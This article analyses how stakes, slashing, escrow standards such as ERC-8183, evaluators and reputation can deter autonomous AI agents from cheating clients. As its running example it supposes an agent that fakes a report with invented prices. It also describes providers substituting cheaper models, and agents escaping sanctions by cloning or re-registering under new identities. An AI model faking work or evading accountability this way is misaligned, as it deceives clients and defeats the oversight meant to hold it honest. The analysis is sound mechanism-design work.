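# Stakes, escrow and reputation as ways to govern autonomous AI agents

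## What problem do stakes, escrow and reputation solve for autonomous agents?

An autonomous AI agent is a software system, usually built on a language model, that takes on tasks, acts and makes payments with little human supervision. These agents now buy and sell data, computing time and finished work, and some of their customers are other agents. Each has a principal, the person or organisation that controls it and keeps its earnings, but a customer often cannot find out who that is. Designers of agent markets rely on two kinds of mechanism to keep trade honest. Economic enforcement makes misconduct cost money directly, through deposits that a cheat can lose and payments that a third party holds back. Reputation links a record of past conduct to a name across jobs, so an agent that cheats loses future business.

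### A job for ten dollars

Suppose a client pays an agent it has never dealt with, the provider, $10 in advance for a report on second-hand forklift prices. Honest work costs the provider $6 in data, computing time and model fees, while a fluent fake full of invented prices costs nothing. The provider therefore earns $4 if it does the work and $10 if it cheats. The client can check only part of the report and catches a fake half the time; honest work always passes. Catching a fake doesn't change what the provider earns, because it has already been paid. Over a hundred jobs, a provider that always cheats earns $1,000 and an honest one earns $400, even though about fifty of the cheated clients notice.

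Part of the client's problem is that it can't tell before buying which agents can do the job. Suppose a good report is worth $10 to the client and half the agents produce junk. A report from an agent picked at random is then worth $5 on average. If the client offers no more than that, honest providers can't cover the $6 their work costs, so they leave and the share of junk rises. Economists call this adverse selection, and the remedy is information about which agents are good.

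With hidden effort, by contrast, the agent can write the report, but the client doubts that it will do so once paid. Knowing that the agent is capable does not help, since a capable agent saves the same $6 by faking the work. Economists call this problem moral hazard, which *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?* (2025) describes as one party's opportunity to profit, at the other's expense, from actions the other cannot observe. The client therefore needs a consequence for cheating.

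The market for paid access to language models already has this problem. Providers usually charge by the token, a short chunk of text, but the customer sees only the text. *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?* gives the example of a model that writes "Damascus" in two tokens while the provider reports and bills for four. A provider can also run a cheaper model than the one it sells. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) gives the example of replacing a Llama model with 405 billion parameters with the 70-billion version to save on hardware. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) audited unofficial resellers and found that substitution was widespread. One reseller's "GPT-5" matched the fingerprint of GLM-4-9B, a far smaller model.

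Checking helps, but only partly. If a provider substitutes on only some requests, no single response reveals it, as *API-TAIL* (2026) points out. The paper proposes a statistical test that scores many responses together. In 13 of 16 settings, the test detected substitution on one request in ten at least 69 per cent of the time. That helps an auditor, but it is little use to somebody buying one report. The one-half in the forklift job is an invented number, but it is realistic to assume that a check works only some of the time.

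### What holds a human firm to its word

If a human contractor takes the money and delivers junk, the client can sue, a licensing body can bar the contractor from the trade, and the bad reputation is hard to lose. In *An Economy of AI Agents*, Hadfield and Koh (2025) stress how much these threats depend on legal infrastructure. A firm has to register with a state before it can sue or be sued in that state's courts, and even a private credit rating agency depends on legally defined identities. They wrote that AI agents had no equivalent infrastructure.

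Nobody can sue or prosecute an AI agent, because AI systems have no legal personality. The Law Commission (2025), which reviews the law of England and Wales, made this point in its discussion paper *AI and the Law*. It also warned of "liability gaps", cases in which no person is liable for what a system did, but added that autonomy does not guarantee such gaps. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce was more confident in a July 2026 legal statement. According to the law firm Freshfields, it concluded that English law can generally deal with harm from AI by allocating responsibility among the people and companies involved. The statement is not law, though English judges have adopted earlier ones, according to Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified?*.

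That answer works only if the client can find one of those people and collect from them. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) notes that a principal may live in another jurisdiction, be dead, have no money or be hard to locate. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) adds owners who hide behind anonymous shell companies, and owners who can be found but argue that nobody could have foreseen what the agent did. That last defence is probably weaker than it sounds, at least in negligence, where the Law Commission observes that even a very small risk can count as foreseeable. Even with a strong claim, though, hiring a lawyer over a $10 report would cost more than the report is worth. The same is true when the contractor is human, which is why clients in small trades rely so heavily on licences and reputation.

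Licensing rules have force because people who lose their licence can no longer make a living from the licensed work. Hadfield and Koh think that agents working in fields such as law or finance may need something similar, though this is only a proposal. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) observes that an agent can currently create other agents with no registration and no record of the authority under which each one acts. A ban on one agent would therefore leave the agents it had created free to keep operating.

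Software differs most from a firm in how easily it can change its identity. People cannot easily change their faces or their acquaintances, which makes it hard for them to escape sanctions. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* calls this difficulty "identity friction". An agent under sanction may be able to clone itself and get new credentials. The paper compares this to a phoenix company, a business that shuts down to shed its liabilities and reopens under another name. Reopening a company still takes paperwork, whereas Arbel and colleagues reckon that starting a new copy of a model is "millions of times easier" than stealing a human identity or manufacturing a corporate one. Switching off the offending agent also achieves little if its principal can start an identical one the same day.

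### The agent, the principal and the name on the account

A penalty deters only a party that cares about it. In the forklift job, the principal gets the $10 and keeps it even after deleting the agent. A mechanism therefore has to affect the principal to address most of the economic incentives to cheat.

Arbel and colleagues separate "thin" identity, which connects an agent's acts to some human, from "thick" identity, which picks out the agent itself as a lasting unit with coherent goals. They argue that thin identity will not be enough, because agents make many decisions that no human conceives of or reviews. An honest principal may own an agent that cuts corners. They propose a new kind of company, owned by humans and run by AIs, with assets a court could seize, so that the AIs in charge would have something to lose. *Law at the Speed of AI* describes the situation without such a reform,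 in which no sanction reaches the agent and the responsible person cannot supervise each act. Fining the principal can still help, but unless the agent itself takes the money into account, the fine works by making the principal choose agents more carefully and watch them more closely.

Identifying an agent also doesn't make anyone accountable for it. A cryptographic key or a registry number can prove that whoever signed today's message also signed last month's, but not who holds the key or whether anyone could make that person pay. *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) distinguishes "protocol identity" from "economic identity" in this way, and finds only the first in Ethereum's *ERC-8004*, a standard for public registries of agents. An entry in those registries is a digital token that its owner can transfer, so a good record can pass to someone who didn't earn it.

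*Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) proposes barring agents from the market until their cryptographic identifiers are bound to the verified legal identities of their owners. The rule would also cover agents created by other agents. It would restore much of the recourse that clients have against a human firm, but it would exclude anyone who cannot or will not give a legal name. When *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) surveyed such schemes, they were at too early a stage to judge whether they would work at scale.

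### The instruments

Agents can make thousands of decisions in an instant. *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025) concludes that humans often won't be able to oversee them in real time, so guardrails have to be in place beforehand. Stakes and escrow meet that requirement because the parties give up control of the money before the work begins.

A *stake* is money that a provider locks up in advance and can lose for misconduct. An honest provider gets it back, so it mainly gives up the use of the money in the meantime. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* proposes reviving a similar Roman arrangement for AI. Roman slave owners could set up a separate fund, the *peculium*, with which an enslaved person did business, and the owner's liability was limited to the value of the fund. Similarly, someone harmed by an agent can recover no more than the value of the stake, unless they have another claim against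 the agent's principal.

*Slashing* means taking part or all of a stake after somebody has established a fault, so a provider keeps its whole stake if nobody establishes the fault. *Distributional AGI Safety* suggests giving the money to the injured client or to a common insurance pool, with an independent AI overseer verifying that the agent acted maliciously or negligently.

In *escrow*, a third party or a program holds the client's payment until the work is accepted or rejected, then passes it to the provider or returns it. This stops the provider from running off with the fee and the client from taking the work without paying. An *evaluator*, which may be the client, an outside judge or another piece of software, decides whether to release the payment, refund it or slash a stake. A careless or dishonest evaluator can undermine both escrow and stakes.

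*Reputation* is a record of past conduct that others use to decide whom to hire. Gatta and colleagues treat it as a form of capital, valuable because it brings in business. They track both the score and the amount of evidence behind it, which separates a five-star rating based on three customers from one based on three thousand. Reputation is relevant to both of the client's problems because it helps to show which agents are good and gives a good agent something to lose.

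Reputation can do the second job only where there is a *persistent identity*, an identifier that stays with the same accountable party and is costly to abandon and replace. The *re-entry cost* is everything a provider pays or loses by starting again under a new identity: registration fees, perhaps a new stake, and above all the months of low income before strangers trust the new name. Where that cost is low, a provider can escape a bad record by returning under a new identity (*whitewashing*). It can also run many identities at once to gain influence or fake independent opinions (a *Sybil attack*). In an *exit scam*, the provider builds up trust, cheats once on a large scale and leaves.

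### Blockchains, and when the parts arrived

Many live agent markets run on blockchains. A blockchain is a ledger that many independent computers copy and keep in sync under shared rules, so no single operator can secretly change an old entry. A smart contract is a program on the ledger that can hold money and pay it out when its conditions are met. It can check whether a deadline has passed, but it cannot determine whether the forklift prices are right unless an evaluator, or a test the evaluator has chosen, supplies the answer. Anyone can create an address on an open blockchain without a legal name or a bank account, which suits software but also makes new identities easy to create.

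Escrow and ratings do not need an open ledger. A bank, a solicitor or a marketplace company can hold a payment, and an ordinary database can store star ratings. A company in the middle can also demand proof of identity or remove cheats from its platform, which an open ledger does not do by itself, but the client then has to trust the company.

The main building blocks for agents are recent. *Introducing x402* (Reppel, Dalal and Kim, 2025), published on 6 May 2025, announced a protocol from the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase that lets software pay for a web request in stablecoins, tokens designed to hold the value of a currency such as the dollar. The protocol has since processed hundreds of millions of transactions, according to The Block's *What is Coinbase's x402 protocol?*. *ERC-8004* (De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis, 2025) proposed its registries on 13 August 2025, and they went live on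 the main network of Ethereum, a large public blockchain, in January 2026, according to Live Bitcoin News' *ERC-8004 Mainnet Launch* (2026). *ERC-8183* (Crapis, Lim and colleagues, 2026) added a draft standard for job escrow on 25 February 2026. An x402 payment settles before the server returns anything, so the client pays first, as in the forklift job, whereas ERC-8183 holds the money until an evaluator rules on the work or a deadline passes.

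## How do a stake and an escrow deter cheating?

A stake puts the provider's own money at risk, and an escrow puts its fee at risk. Whether that is enough to keep the provider honest depends on how much it saves by cheating, how often the evaluator notices, and how often the evaluator fails honest work by mistake.

### The life of a stake

Suppose a market requires the forklift agent to lock a $12 stake in a smart contract before it takes a job. If the client later alleges that the agent invented the prices, an evaluator reviews the evidence. If the evaluator upholds the claim, the contract slashes some or all of the stake; otherwise, the stake stays locked and continues to cover the agent's work. In the model in *A Repeated-Game Framework for Incentives in Decentralized Infrastructure Protocols* (Qazi, 2026), a slashed provider can't work again until it restores its stake. Qazi writes about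 networks whose members supply storage, wireless coverage or computing from their own hardware, but those networks have the same problem of hidden effort.

One advantage of using a smart contract is that the punishment is automatic. An employer who threatens a penalty may later decide that imposing it isn't worth the trouble, but Qazi points out that a smart contract must slash the stake once it has recorded a failure.

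Without a delay on withdrawals, an agent could deliver a fake and take back its $12 stake before the client opened the report. Markets therefore keep the stake locked for a set period after the agent asks for it back. That period has to be long enough for the client to find a fault and the evaluator to rule on it. A seven-day delay is useless if the client discovers that the prices are invented only when it phones a dealer three weeks later. But a long delay also costs honest agents money. If an agent could earn 12 per cent a year on its money elsewhere, each month of lock-up costs it about one cent per dollar.

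The stake also has to grow with the amount of work it covers. An agent that takes a hundred jobs at once on a single $12 stake can save $600 by faking all of them. Gatta and colleagues therefore set the stake as a share of the volume an agent handles. In their model, the agent can also steal money that clients have entrusted to it. An agent that handles $1,000 for a 2 per cent fee and could steal half the money would earn $20 by being honest or $500 by stealing. It needs a stake of at least $480, even if slashing is certain and its other costs are zero.

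### The life of an escrow

ERC-8183, the draft escrow standard by Crapis and colleagues, gives every job one of six states. A job starts as *open* when the client creates it, names an evaluator and sets a deadline. Either side may then propose a price, although the standard's sample code lets only the provider do so. After that, the job can move only in these ways:

| Change of state | Who can trigger it | What happens to the money |
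|---|---|---|
| Open to funded | Client | The payment goes into escrow |
| Open to rejected | Client | Nothing, as the escrow is still empty |
| Funded to submitted | Provider | It stays in escrow |
| Funded to rejected | Evaluator | The client gets it back |
| Submitted to completed | Evaluator | The provider gets it, minus any fees |
| Submitted to rejected | Evaluator | The client gets it back |
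| Funded or submitted to expired | Anyone, once the deadline has passed | The client gets it back |

Once the client has funded the job, it can't take the money back on its own before the deadline, which protects a provider that has started work. However, the standard allows the client to be the evaluator, and a client in that role can reject the report and keep both the report and the $10. The provider gives the contract only a reference to the work, such as a digital fingerprint of the file, so the contract can't detect whether the client is using a report it rejected.

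An evaluator that does nothing also hurts the provider. If the deadline passes without a ruling, anyone can trigger the refund, even if the provider submitted good work on time. (A market may restrict this step to the client, but the standard recommends letting anyone do it.) The provider cannot appeal, because the standard has no procedure for disputes.

ERC-8183 doesn't require a stake from the provider either. A market that wants one has to add it, perhaps through a "hook", an optional contract that runs before and after most steps and can block them. One of the standard's example hooks requires an agent hired to exchange one token for another to deposit the tokens it has obtained before it can submit the job. No hook can block the refund after the deadline.

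### How large does the stake have to be?

The forklift agent spends $6 on an honest report and nothing on a fake, and the evaluator catches half the fakes. Suppose the client pays the $10 in advance and the agent has posted a stake of *S* dollars. Honest work earns $4, and the agent gets its stake back. A fake earns $10 minus an expected loss of 0.5*S*. Honesty pays at least as well as cheating when

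0.5*S* ≥ 6,

so the stake must be at least $12. At exactly $12 the agent is indifferent, and a cautious market would ask for a little more. The $10 price plays no part in this calculation, because the agent keeps the fee whether or not it cheats.

Now suppose the client uses escrow and the agent posts no stake. A fake earns $10 if it passes and nothing if the evaluator catches it, an average of $5. Honest work still earns only $4, so the agent cheats. Escrow alone deters cheating here only if the evaluator catches at least 60 per cent of fakes. When honest work is less profitable, the evaluator has to catch a larger share of fakes. At a price of $7, the agent would earn $1 honestly, and the evaluator would have to catch at least six fakes in seven.

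With both mechanisms, a fake earns an average of $5 − 0.5*S*, where *S* is the stake, so a $2 stake reduces this to $4. The payment in escrow deters cheating as much as a $10 stake would, but the client puts up that money, so the agent only has to add $2. To deter cheating, the detection rate multiplied by the sum of the stake and the fee must be at least the $6 the agent saves by cheating.

| Share of fakes caught | Smallest stake, payment in advance | Smallest stake, payment in escrow |
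|---|---|---|
| 90% | $6.67 | none |
| 60% | $10 | none |
| 50% | $12 | $2 |
| 25% | $24 | $14 |
| 10% | $60 | $50 |

### When honest providers stay out

So far the evaluator has never failed an honest report. Let *e* be the share of honest reports that it fails by mistake, and let *c* be the cost of tying up one dollar of stake for one job. Cheating now raises the agent's chance of losing its stake from *e* to one half, where before it rose from zero. With payment in advance, the deterrence condition becomes

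(0.5 − *e*)*S* ≥ 6.

The capital cost *c* does not appear, because a cheat ties up the same money as an honest agent. Qazi calls the difference in the brackets the "detection gap", and the gain from cheating divided by this gap the "deterrence ratio". Qazi proves that no stake can deter cheating if the evaluator can only pass or fail work and fakes fail no more often than honest work. In that case, a larger stake punishes honest agents at least as much as cheats.

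An honest agent also has to find the job worth taking. Its $4 profit must cover what it expects to lose to mistakes and to locked-up capital:

(*e* + *c*)*S* ≤ 4.

If the evaluator wrongly fails 5 per cent of honest reports and a month's lock-up costs 1 per cent of the stake, the stake has to be $13.33. The honest agent then loses an average of 67 cents per job to wrongful slashing and 13 cents to capital costs, and keeps $3.20. If the evaluator wrongly fails 20 per cent, the stake has to rise to $20 and the two costs total $4.20 per job. Honest agents then lose money on average, so they stay out unless the client pays at least 20 cents more.

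Escrow hardly helps with this problem. At a 20 per cent error rate, the agent needs a stake of $10 on top of the $10 fee, and an honest agent risks losing both to a wrong ruling. It expects to lose $4 to such rulings and another 10 cents in capital costs, so it would still be better off turning the job down. Escrow reduces the capital an agent has to lock up, but the agent can still lose the same total to a wrong ruling.

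If capital were free, the two conditions would together require that the evaluator's false-alarm rate, divided by its detection rate, not exceed the honest agent's profit as a share of the price. On the forklift job that share is 40 per cent, so an evaluator that catches half the fakes may wrongly fail up to a fifth of honest reports. If competition pushed the price down to $6.50, the limit for the same evaluator would fall below 4 per cent. Stakes are therefore hardest to use in competitive markets with low prices, where clients have the least to spend on careful evaluation.

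A market can save on evaluation by checking jobs at random, as long as agents can't tell in advance which ones it will check. Qazi shows that the stake must then rise in inverse proportion to the share of jobs checked. If the evaluator with a 5 per cent error rate checks one job in ten, the stake rises from $13.33 to $133.33. Wrongful slashing still costs the honest agent 67 cents per job on average, because it happens a tenth as often but takes ten times as much. The cost of capital rises from 13 cents to $1.33 per job, so the agent keeps $2 instead of $3.20.

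Very large stakes can also change what honest agents do. Qazi's result assumes that an agent can't lower its risk of failing by spending more than honest work requires. Without that assumption, a big enough penalty makes such spending worthwhile. For example, the forklift agent might pad its report with whatever it expects the evaluator to look for.

### Bonds, and people with nothing to lose

Economists worked out most of this for human employees. In *Law Enforcement, Malfeasance, and Compensation of Enforcers*, Becker and Stigler (1974) asked how a government can stop its officials from taking bribes. According to the study notes *Becker Stigler (1974)* (2016), the government in their model sets wages over two periods, given the value of a bribe and the chance of catching an official who takes one. High wages can deter bribery because an official who loses the job also loses the wages.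 They are expensive, but the government can recover the money by charging an entrance fee. An official who pays the fee and earns it back through honest service is in much the same position as an agent with a stake.

In *Employee Crime and the Monitoring Puzzle*, Dickens, Katz and colleagues (1989) showed that in a simple model of the firm, the cheapest way to deter cheating is to require very large bonds and rarely check workers. Yet up-front bonds were rare, and about 7 per cent of American private-sector workers outside farming were supervisors or inspectors in 1983. Workers' lack of cash seemed an inadequate explanation, because firms could at least have taken what workers had. Dickens and colleagues found legal limits on penalty clauses and damage to morale more convincing.

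Dickens and colleagues also considered that an employer holding a bond may be tempted to call an honest worker a shirker and keep the money. Giving forfeited bonds to charity does not remove the problem, since the employer can still threaten forfeiture to make the worker accept lower pay. They doubted that this problem kept the typical employer from requiring bonds. It is a more serious worry in an agent market where the client also evaluates the work, because a stranger buying one report has less reason than an employer to care about a reputation for fairness.

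*The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) studies people who cannot pay for the harm they cause. Someone with $30,000 who faces a possible $100,000 judgment will act as if the judgment were $30,000, because that is all a court can take. In Shavell's model, when people must pay for every accident they cause, those with very few assets take no care, and beyond that point care increases with wealth. An agent whose principal empties its account every night is an extreme case of this problem. A stake ensures that there is something to take, but an untraceable principal will treat the stake as the most it can lose.

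A stake large enough to stop deliberate faking may therefore do little to prevent carelessness. Suppose a $3 check on the report would remove a 1 per cent chance of an error that costs the client $1,000. The check is worth $10 to the client but at most 12 cents to an agent with a $12 stake, so the agent skips it. Making the check worthwhile for the agent would take a $300 stake, even if the evaluator always traced the error to the agent.

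Shavell found that a negligence rule, which makes people pay only if they failed to take proper care, gives them a stronger incentive to take care, because doing so removes their liability altogether instead of only making an accident less likely. A market could do the same by slashing an agent's stake if it skipped a required check, but not if it made the check and was still wrong. In the example, a $3 stake would be enough if the evaluator could always tell whether the agent had made the check.

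Demanding large stakes from everyone keeps out some providers that ought to be in the market. In *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, Shavell (2005) gives the example of a chemical plant that could cause millions of dollars of damage but whose expected damage is only about $100,000. Requiring owners to have $2 million would exclude some who could pay the expected cost and would run the plant fairly safely. Compulsory insurance is an alternative, and Shavell concludes that it tends to improve incentives when insurers can observe how careful their customers are. When they can't, insurance weakens the incentive to take care and may be worse than an asset requirement.

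### Faults that a program can prove

Some faults can be proved without anyone's judgement. Several blockchains require the computers that vote on new entries to lock up a stake, and slash any that sign two contradictory votes. Anyone who finds the two votes can send them to a program, which checks that the same key signed both and that they conflict. The program never flags consistent votes as contradictory, but it can't distinguish fraud from carelessness, such as running a backup machine with the same key. A program can also check proofs that a provider is still storing a client's data. Qazi notes that Filecoin, a storage network, slashes providers whose proofs fail.

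Large stakes make sense for faults of this kind because, with no false alarms, an honest agent pays only for its locked-up capital. On the forklift job, a $300 stake would cost an honest agent $3 of its $4 profit and would deter cheating even if only one fake in fifty were detected.

No program can settle by rule whether a translated sentence is stilted or merely plain, and two good translators will render the same page differently. A person or model has to compare the translation with what the client wanted, and will sometimes be wrong. The same is true of research, advice, design and most writing. *The Comprehension-Gated Agent Economy* (Baxi, 2026) proposes a market that admits only tasks whose requirements a machine can verify. Baxi acknowledges that this excludes open-ended creative work, exploratory research and strategic reasoning without well-defined objectives. Those categories cover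 much of what clients would want from an agent built on a language model.

In many jobs, a program can check only part of the work. It can check that the forklift report arrived on time, lists fifty prices and gives a working link for each, but not whether the agent chose representative machines or just the fifty that were easiest to find. Software often comes with tests that a program can run, but passing them is good evidence only if they cover what the client cares about. A stricter specification makes more faults provable, but it takes the client more work to write, and an agent might meet it without serving its purpose.

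Qazi expects networks that sell computing or answers from AI models to be the hardest to police, because auditors have to sample outputs and look for differences between honest work and a cheap substitute. As substitutes improve, the detection gap shrinks towards zero. If an evaluator fails 5 per cent of honest forklift reports and 6 per cent of fakes, the required stake is $600, and an honest agent would expect to lose $30 of it on every $10 job.

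### Ways of judging the work

*Re-running the task* is the most direct check. In the August 2025 draft of Ethereum's ERC-8004, an agent can ask a validator to repeat a job from a record of its inputs and output. The validator has its own stake and returns a score from 0 to 100, while the protocol that organises the check sets the rules for slashing. Re-running works well when the same inputs always give the same output. But language models often word an answer differently each time, and the dealers may have changed their prices between runs, so someone has to decide whether two different reports are both acceptable. Re-running the forklift job also costs another $6. Repeating one job in ten cuts the average to 60 cents a job, but even if a re-run exposed every fake, the stake would have to be $60 to deter cheating when payment is made in advance.

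A *cryptographic proof* can show that a particular program produced a particular output, without anyone rerunning the program. This would expose a provider that sells one model and runs another. Related proofs can show that text came from a given website, which would catch invented forklift prices. Neither kind of proof shows that a report is good, since the right model can write a bad report from genuine web pages.

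*Trusted hardware* offers similar evidence. A sealed section of a chip runs the program and signs a statement of what it ran. The client has to trust the chip's maker and the seal, and still learns nothing about quality. These techniques are most useful when the client mainly fears substitution. The trade publication CryptoSlate described staking, cryptographic proof and trusted hardware as possible ways to verify agents' work, none of them yet a settled standard.

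*A jury* can judge the translation, and its main benefit may be fewer wrongful slashings. Suppose each of three jurors wrongly fails 5 per cent of honest reports and catches half the fakes, and their errors are independent. A majority vote wrongly fails only 0.7 per cent of honest reports, but it still catches just half the fakes. If each juror caught 70 per cent of the fakes, the majority would catch 78 per cent. Three jurors that are copies of one language model will tend to make the same mistakes, so voting adds little. Juries are also expensive for small jobs. Three jurors at a dollar each would use up most of the $4 profit on the forklift report, so a market would probably call them only when somebody disputes a ruling.

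*A named evaluator* is the cheapest arrangement and the one assumed by ERC-8183, the standard by Crapis and colleagues. The standard requires only a blockchain address for the evaluator, which may belong to the client, an outside reviewer or a smart contract that checks a proof. In the standard's discussion forum, one developer building on it welcomed this flexibility because a panel of reviewers or a trusted-hardware service can later replace a single judge. Until then, the ruling depends on one party, which may be careless or take a bribe. Another participant proposed that evaluators post stakes of their own and that the contract assign them at random, with larger stakes improving their odds of selection, so that clients can't choose their judge. Somebody would then have to decide when an evaluator has ruled badly enough to lose its stake, and if the job was a translation, that is no easier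 than judging the translation itself.

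## When does the fear of losing a reputation keep an agent honest?

An agent that has posted no stake can still lose future jobs by cheating. Whether that loss deters cheating depends on how profitable those jobs would be and how easily the agent could win them back under another name.

### The premium that honest sellers have to earn

Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, modelled a market without courts, in which the only punishment for a firm that cheats is losing its customers. Their assumptions favour honesty, since customers tell one another about any cheating at no cost and nobody buys from that firm again. Even so, firms in the model always cheat if competition has pushed the price down to the cost of good work, because a firm that makes no profit on honest work loses nothing when its customers leave.

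A firm has reason to stay honest only if its price exceeds its cost by enough that its future profits outweigh what it would gain by cheating now. Klein and Leffler compare this premium to "protection money" paid by customers. New firms would normally enter and undercut the price, but customers who understand the market refuse a lower one because they know a firm charging it would do better to cheat. Firms compete instead by spending money on things that lose their value if the customers leave, such as an expensive sign with the firm's name on it, and this spending works like collateral.

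The premium also repays sellers for building a reputation in the first place, as Shapiro (1983) showed in *Premiums for High Quality Products as Returns to Reputations*. An earlier version, Shapiro's *Premiums for High Quality Products as Rents to Reputation* (1980), gives the price as

*p* = *c* + *r*(*c* − *c*₀),

where *c* is the cost of good work, *c*₀ is the cost of the worst work a seller could pass off as good, and *r* is the interest rate between one sale and the next. An honest forklift report costs $6 and a fake costs nothing, so the price has to be 6 + 6*r* dollars. New sellers have to start at the price of the worst quality. Otherwise, somebody could enter, sell one bad item at a profit and leave. A new forklift agent would therefore have to give its first report away, lose $6 on it, and recover the money from the premium on later reports.

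### The forklift job, repeated

Suppose the forklift agent takes one $10 job after another, each paid in advance, and no client hires it again once anyone catches it cheating. Let *δ*, the discount factor, be the value to the agent today of a dollar it would earn on its next job. It is less than one because later money is worth less and the next job may never come. For an agent that does several jobs a day, interest hardly matters, so *δ* is essentially the chance of another job.

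An honest agent earns $4 on every job, which makes its whole career worth

*V* = 4 + 4*δ* + 4*δ*² + … = 4/(1 − *δ*).

A fake saves the agent $6 now. If clients catch a share *d* of fakes, the agent also takes a chance *d* of losing every job from the next one onwards, and those jobs are worth *δV* today. Honesty pays when

*dδV* ≥ 6.

*δ* has to be at least 0.6 if clients catch every fake, and at least 0.75 if they catch half. At 0.75, the agent's future jobs are worth $12, the same as the smallest stake that would deter it if it had no future jobs to lose.

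These are modest requirements. An agent with a 75 per cent chance of another job after each one can expect four jobs on average, including the current one. But the requirement rises quickly under less favourable conditions:

| Conditions | Lowest discount factor | Jobs the agent must expect |
|---|---|---|
| Clients catch every fake at once | 0.60 | 2.5 |
| Clients catch half the fakes | 0.75 | 4 |
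| They catch half, and wrongly fail 5% of honest reports | 0.80 | 5 |
| They catch every fake, but only after the agent has sold ten | 0.95 | 20 |
| They catch half, and the price is $6.50 | 0.96 | 25 |

Wrongful failures narrow the gap between how often honest and dishonest agents fail, as they do with stakes, and they can also end an honest agent's career. If one failure means permanent exclusion and clients wrongly fail 5 per cent of honest reports, an honest agent lasts only about twenty jobs on average.

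The table also assumes that the agent does one job at a time. With a discount factor of 0.95, an honest career is worth $80. If the agent can accept nine jobs at once and deliver nine fakes before the first client opens the file, it collects $90. Raising the price helps only up to a point, because every fake then earns more too. In Klein and Leffler's model, at an interest rate of 5 per cent, some price will deter cheating as long as a cheat doesn't expand its output more than twentyfold. They thought this condition reasonable because most firms' costs rise steeply when they stretch production that far. The condition is much less likely to hold for software that can write a thousand reports in the time a client takes to read one. A market that relies on reputation may therefore need to limit how many unfinished jobs an agent can hold.

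The threat of lost business also fails if everyone knows when the business will end. If a principal announces that it will switch its agent off after a certain job, the agent has no reason to do that job honestly. Clients who realise this won't pay for it, so the same reasoning then applies to the job before it, and so on back to the first. Klein and Leffler point out that this reasoning depends on a known final date. Reputation can still work if clients know only that the agent will stop some day.

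### The cost of coming back

Klein and Leffler assumed that a firm caught cheating couldn't return to the industry under a new name. Suppose instead that the forklift agent can come back by paying a re-entry cost *K*, after which clients treat it as they did before. A fake now puts *K* at risk instead of the agent's whole future. If clients catch half the fakes, honesty pays when

0.5*δK* ≥ 6, or *K* ≥ 12/*δ*.

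With a discount factor of 0.95, the re-entry cost has to be at least $12.63, slightly more than the $12 stake because the agent pays it later, when it wants its next job. With a discount factor of 0.75, it has to be $16, the full value of a career in this market, so any higher cost would keep the agent out for good.

The re-entry cost thus serves the same purpose as a stake, but nobody has to hold the money or decide whether to take it. Clients only have to stop hiring the old name. If re-entry is free, the condition fails at every discount factor, so the agent does better by faking every report and changing its name, however patient it is. Clients who understand this will not pay any agent in advance.

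Gatta and colleagues count the income an agent loses while it rebuilds demand as part of the cost of starting again. This loss is hard to turn into a reliable deterrent, because an agent that has just started has little to lose. Suppose clients pay a new name $7 instead of $10 for each of its first five jobs. With a discount factor of 0.95, an established agent that started again and worked honestly would lose $13.57, which looks like enough to deter faking. But a new agent caught faking its very first job would lose only $2.44 by starting again, because it would be set back by just one job. It would do better to fake that job, and an established agent can plan to do the same when it returns, so its loss is smaller than $13.57. Shapiro avoids this problem by having newcomers sell at the price of the worst quality, so they gain nothing by faking.

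### Why free names make people distrust newcomers

Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, asked how much cooperation can survive when anyone can take a new name for free. In their model, players in a large group are paired at random each round. If both cooperate, each gains one point, and if both cheat, neither gains anything. If only one cheats, the cheater gains two points and the other player loses one. Everyone can look up what each name has done. After each round, newcomers replace some of the players.

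If names are permanent, a simple rule keeps everyone honest: cooperate with everybody, including newcomers, except players who broke the rule in the previous round. The rule fails if players can change names freely, because a cheat can return as a newcomer and receive the same welcome. The players could instead all stop cooperating as soon as anyone cheats. That would deter cheating under any name, but a single malicious player or accidental mistake would end all cooperation, and in a large group somebody makes a mistake in almost every round.

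Making newcomers "pay their dues" is more robust. A newcomer cooperates with established players, who cheat it some of the time. It accepts this because it will soon be established itself, and an established player avoids misconduct because it would be treated as a newcomer again. If a share *α* of players leaves after each round, this arrangement reduces the average payoff by a fraction *α*/(2 − *α*), which is about 5 per cent when a tenth of the players leave and 11 per cent when a fifth do. The loss would be high in a market where principals create and delete agents every day.

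Friedman and Resnick proved that, in a large group with occasional mistakes, no stable arrangement does noticeably better than one that transfers value from newcomers to established players. Established players must be well enough off, compared with newcomers, that they don't gain by cheating and returning under a new identity. A transfer creates that difference with the least loss to the group. Making newcomers begin with small, low-value dealings loses more, because nobody receives what the newcomers give up. Punishing only the returning cheats would be fairer, but other players can't tell them from genuine newcomers.

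Newcomers to online markets faced similar dues at the time. An eBay seller might wait for a new buyer's cheque to clear before posting the goods, but post to an established buyer at once. When people traded cards for the game *Magic*, a trader without a reputation had to send their card first and hope the other would reciprocate.

An entry fee makes the dues explicit and can remove the need to mistreat newcomers, but one fee won't suit everybody. In one of Friedman and Resnick's examples, poor players value money a hundred times as much as rich ones, so a fee high enough to deter the rich from cheating and paying again to re-enter keeps the poor out. Agent markets would face this problem if a hobbyist and a large company paid the same registration fee. Friedman and Resnick also considered requiring a bond, or stake, for each name. They saw an advantage in fees because a bond requires an authority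 to decide when a player should lose it.

Their preferred solution is a *once-in-a-lifetime identifier*, which an intermediary issues to each person at most once for each "arena", such as a marketplace or a support group. People can still use ordinary names, but others refuse to cooperate with anyone who does, so those who want to trade use the permanent identifier. Newcomers who use it no longer have to pay dues, because everyone knows they can't be returning cheats. In the model, this restores full cooperation except for mistakes.

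The intermediary can certify identifiers without knowing which one belongs to whom. Friedman and Resnick explain the cryptography with an envelope lined with carbon paper. The applicant writes a new identifier on a letter, seals it in the envelope and signs the outside with their real name. The intermediary checks that this person has not applied before, then signs the envelope without opening it. The carbon paper copies the signature onto the letter. The applicant can then take out the letter and show a certified identifier that the intermediary has never seen. In the digital version, called a *blind signature*, the applicant disguises a new cryptographic key with a random number, the intermediary signs the disguised key, and the applicant removes the disguise.

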